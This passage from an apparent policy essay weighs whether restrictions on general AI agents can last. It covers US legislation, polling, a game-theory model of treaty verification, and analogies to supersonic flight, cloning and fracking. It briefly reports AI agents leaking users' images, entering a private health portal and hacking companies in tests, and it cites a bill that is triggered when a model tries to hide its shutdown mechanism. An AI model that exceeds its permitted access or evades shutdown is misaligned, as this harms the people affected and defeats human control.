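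The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 AI Act in court. The state gave way before any judge ruled, replacing the Act with a law based mainly on giving people notice. Lawsuits may therefore weaken a rule even if their legal theory is doubtful.

Congress has moved more slowly. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). In July, they introduced part of a larger package as the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from leading developers (Baeza Garcia 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this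 Summer*).

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding to developers' duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan now wants it to set only a minimum, so that stricter state laws would stand. That would matter for narrow AI because a single large state could then go further than Congress.

Democrats won both chambers in November. Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) links the result to a $2.5 trillion fall in technology shares over the following days. But Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) notes that any new law would have to survive a veto by a president who wants light regulation. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), Democrats have 256 and 55, so they would need at least 34 Republican representatives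 and 12 Republican senators.

### Pressure for tighter rules

The incidents of 2026 countered the pressure to loosen restrictions by making the harm easier to believe in. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, LawAI reports that OpenAI's agents leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and got into a private Australian government health portal. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during tests in May. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development at the frontier.

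*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 percent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The results varied partly because the questions differed. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a lower figure, half, in a survey of voters.

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about 8 in 10 adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important concern for the government (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. The Pew Research Center found that only 43 percent think the United States should lead the AI race, according to the Russian news site АПН's *Что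 думают американцы о лидерстве в ИИ-гонке* (2026).

Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", but voters seem to put more weight on AI's potential harm and less on beating a rival than he does. Their support for restrictions has limits, however. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development, not stop it. A narrow-AI equilibrium would also require withdrawing agents that many of them already use.

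A bipartisan bill described by АПН would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or restrict a model after a loss of control. The triggers include at least 10 deaths, more than $100 million in damage, or an attempt by the model to hide its shutdown mechanism. A summary of the FRONTIER Act by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) describes a similar emergency power, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day and criminal charges for wilful breaches. A $10 million penalty would be about 4.5 percent of Anthropic's daily sales, so the criminal charges would probably deter its managers more. Both bills apply to a particular dangerous model, so a company could keep selling other general agents.

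### When a rival country builds

Governments also have to guess what other countries will do, and the invented figures below show why. Suppose general agents are worth 6 points of income to a country that builds them. If only one country builds them, it gains another 2 points from its lead and its rival loses 3. Agents in one country cause 10 points of expected harm to each country, and agents in both cause 12 points to each.

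| | B restricts | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −13, B: −2 |
| **A builds** | A: −2, B: −13 | A: −6, B: −6 |

A does better by matching B, whether that means restricting (0 instead of −2) or building (−6 instead of −13). Restricting is therefore stable only if both do it, and each needs to be very confident that the other will. With these figures, A does better by restricting only if it thinks the chance that B will restrict is above 78 percent.

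If better technology raises the income from agents to 10 points, a country that builds alone gets 2 points, so it has a reason to build even if its rival restricts. If both build, each gets −2 instead of the 0 they would get if both restricted.

Verification can restore the agreement. If inspectors catch a secret programme early, the rival starts building too and the cheat ends up with −2 instead of 2. Where v is the chance of being caught, cheating is worth

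2(1 − v) − 2v = 2 − 4v

The expected value of cheating to a country is 2 − 4v, where v is the chance of detection, so cheating results in a loss once v is above 50 percent. If other countries also impose trade penalties worth 3 points on a country they catch cheating, the value falls to 2 − 7v, and a 29 percent chance of detection is enough to make cheating a loss. The penalties have no effect without some chance of detection, which is why the draft treaty with monitored data centres has such extensive provisions for inspection.

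All of this assumes that both governments fear the agents. If they expect only 3 points of harm from one country's agents and 4 from both countries' agents, then with the original 6 points of income, each gets 2 when both build. Each would get 0 from restricting together, so neither wants an agreement, and inspectors can't help. In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts makes the related argument that people too readily describe AI as an arms race, when racing makes little sense if the winner's own AI is likely to destroy it.

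Trade penalties can also make an agreement harder to reach. LawAI examines a plan by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that would limit China's access to AI chips and seek a deal with China to test models and limit the use of AI to improve AI systems. LawAI argues that China would have little reason to sign if the chip limits continued, because it would give up its best chance of catching up through better algorithms. In the first table, permanent chip limits that lowered China's payoff by 7 points would leave it with −7 even if both sides restricted, worse than the −6 it gets from a race.

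LawAI would therefore keep the limits for now and offer to lift them in return for a joint slowdown. It compares this to the Cold War agreements that gave the United States and the Soviet Union roughly equal numbers of weapons. It admits that China might then catch up or take the lead, and a president who thinks the winner takes everything is unlikely to accept that.

### Products that reach Europe late

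Companies have already kept some AI products out of the EU. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models for text and images there because the rules were too unpredictable. Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones until April 2025, blaming the EU's competition law for large platforms. OpenAI extended Operator, an early agent that could use a web browser, to many countries in February 2025 but left out the EU.

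These cases are weak evidence about the AI Act, because its duties on general-purpose models had not yet started and the companies complained mainly about privacy and competition law. They do suggest that a firm can manage without European customers for a while, and that it will delay a general product rather than replace it with narrow ones. Apple brought its features to Europe months later and didn't turn them into narrow products in the meantime. Waiting for features that Americans already had gave European businesses another reason to complain about the rules.

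### Supersonic flight over land

The US ban on civil supersonic flight over land lasted more than fifty years. An aircraft flying faster than sound produces a loud boom along its whole path. In 1964 the government tested public tolerance of these booms by producing more than 1,200 of them over Oklahoma City in six months, and about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with them. The Federal Aviation Administration imposed the ban in 1973.

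The supersonic ban blocked little profit. Before it took effect, Congress had stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and Pan Am and TWA had given up their options to buy the British-French Concorde in January 1973. British Airways reportedly made £30 million to £50 million a year from its seven Concordes in good years. At the same profit per aircraft, a fleet of 100 would have earned about £430 million to £710 million a year. This estimate is high because taxpayers had paid to develop the aircraft and most routes were less lucrative than London to New York.

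Breaches were also impossible to hide because everyone under the flight path would hear them. Voters suffered from the noise, while the flights would have mainly benefited a small number of rich passengers.

In January 2025 the American company Boom Supersonic flew a test aircraft faster than sound and reported that no audible boom reached the ground. It also lobbied to change the law. In June, Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land and replace it with a noise standard. The harm that justified the ban now seemed avoidable, and an American manufacturer stood to gain. Makers of general agents could make the same argument for lifting restrictions as their products became safer.

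### Human reproductive cloning

Dozens of countries banned human cloning after scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. The United Nations' 2005 declaration against human cloning is not binding, and no federal law in the United States specifically bans it, although several states do. Even so, nobody has shown that a cloned person exists. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so the obstacle is probably no longer only technical.

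There is no reliable estimate of the profit lost by not cloning humans, but it is probably small. If 1,000 customers a year paid $200,000 each (invented figures), the industry would earn $200 million a year in revenue. Most people who want a child and can't conceive have alternatives such as donated eggs or sperm. Cloning is also risky. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and few doctors would want to be responsible for such failures with human mothers and babies.

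Secret human cloning would be harder to detect than a supersonic flight because pregnancy is private, but a DNA test could prove it afterwards, and the scientist responsible would probably want the credit. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a Chinese court sent him to prison the following year. Governments had little to gain by protecting such work, since a cloned child would take two decades to grow up and would be no more useful to the state than any other child.

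| Technology | Profit at stake | How easily others see a breach | Main reasons for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic flight over US land | Under £1 billion a year, on generous assumptions | Everyone below hears it | Noise, and high costs that made the business weak anyway |
| Human cloning | Perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Hard to discover but easy to prove | Revulsion, danger to children, little national advantage |
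| General agents | Up to about $70 billion a year for Anthropic alone, if investors are right | Hard, since agents can run in ordinary data centres | No lasting restriction yet |

### Technologies that societies declined to pursue

Grace argues that people don't always build whatever pays. Her examples include geoengineering, the genetic modification of people, nuclear power, fracking and some early experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists agreed to suspend in the 1970s. She also notes that American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria for decades, although the infections kill about 500,000 people a year. Human genetic modification is particularly relevant because it could in principle make a country more competitive, yet hardly any country has pursued it and no treaty was needed to stop them.

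Few of these cases, however, involved returns like those from AI. The vaccine might have saved many lives but would not have made any company rich. Genetic modification might benefit a country after a generation, whereas an AI agent can bring in revenue the week it goes on sale. In RAND's model, which involves a lot of guesswork, agents add more to growth than any technology on Grace's list has plausibly offered.

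Fracking bans are probably the best evidence that restrictions can last against commercial pressure. Fracking made the United States the world's largest gas producer, yet France kept its 2011 ban even when gas prices soared in 2022. Britain lifted its restrictions that September but restored them within weeks. Voters can evidently refuse a profitable industry that a rival country embraces. But Europeans could still buy American gas without fracking at home. If a country bought the services of foreign AI agents, it would no longer have a narrow-AI equilibrium, and its own developers would ask why they alone had to stay out of the market.

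Grace's other reply is that a technology likely to cause a disaster is worth less than the profit people expect from it. This is a good argument for a government, which has to account for the disaster's harm, but a weaker one for a company that can lose no more than its assets are worth.

Timing also makes AI harder to restrict. Governments restricted cloning before it had any customers, and the United States banned supersonic flights over land before airlines had bought a fleet for them. General agents already have paying customers, and suppliers have signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars to run them. Ball doubts that anyone could fully control AI now, and would settle for "a modicum of order". He expects any ability that is expensive today to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. Small developers would then have it too, so a restriction that at first applied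 to a few large companies would face many more opponents.
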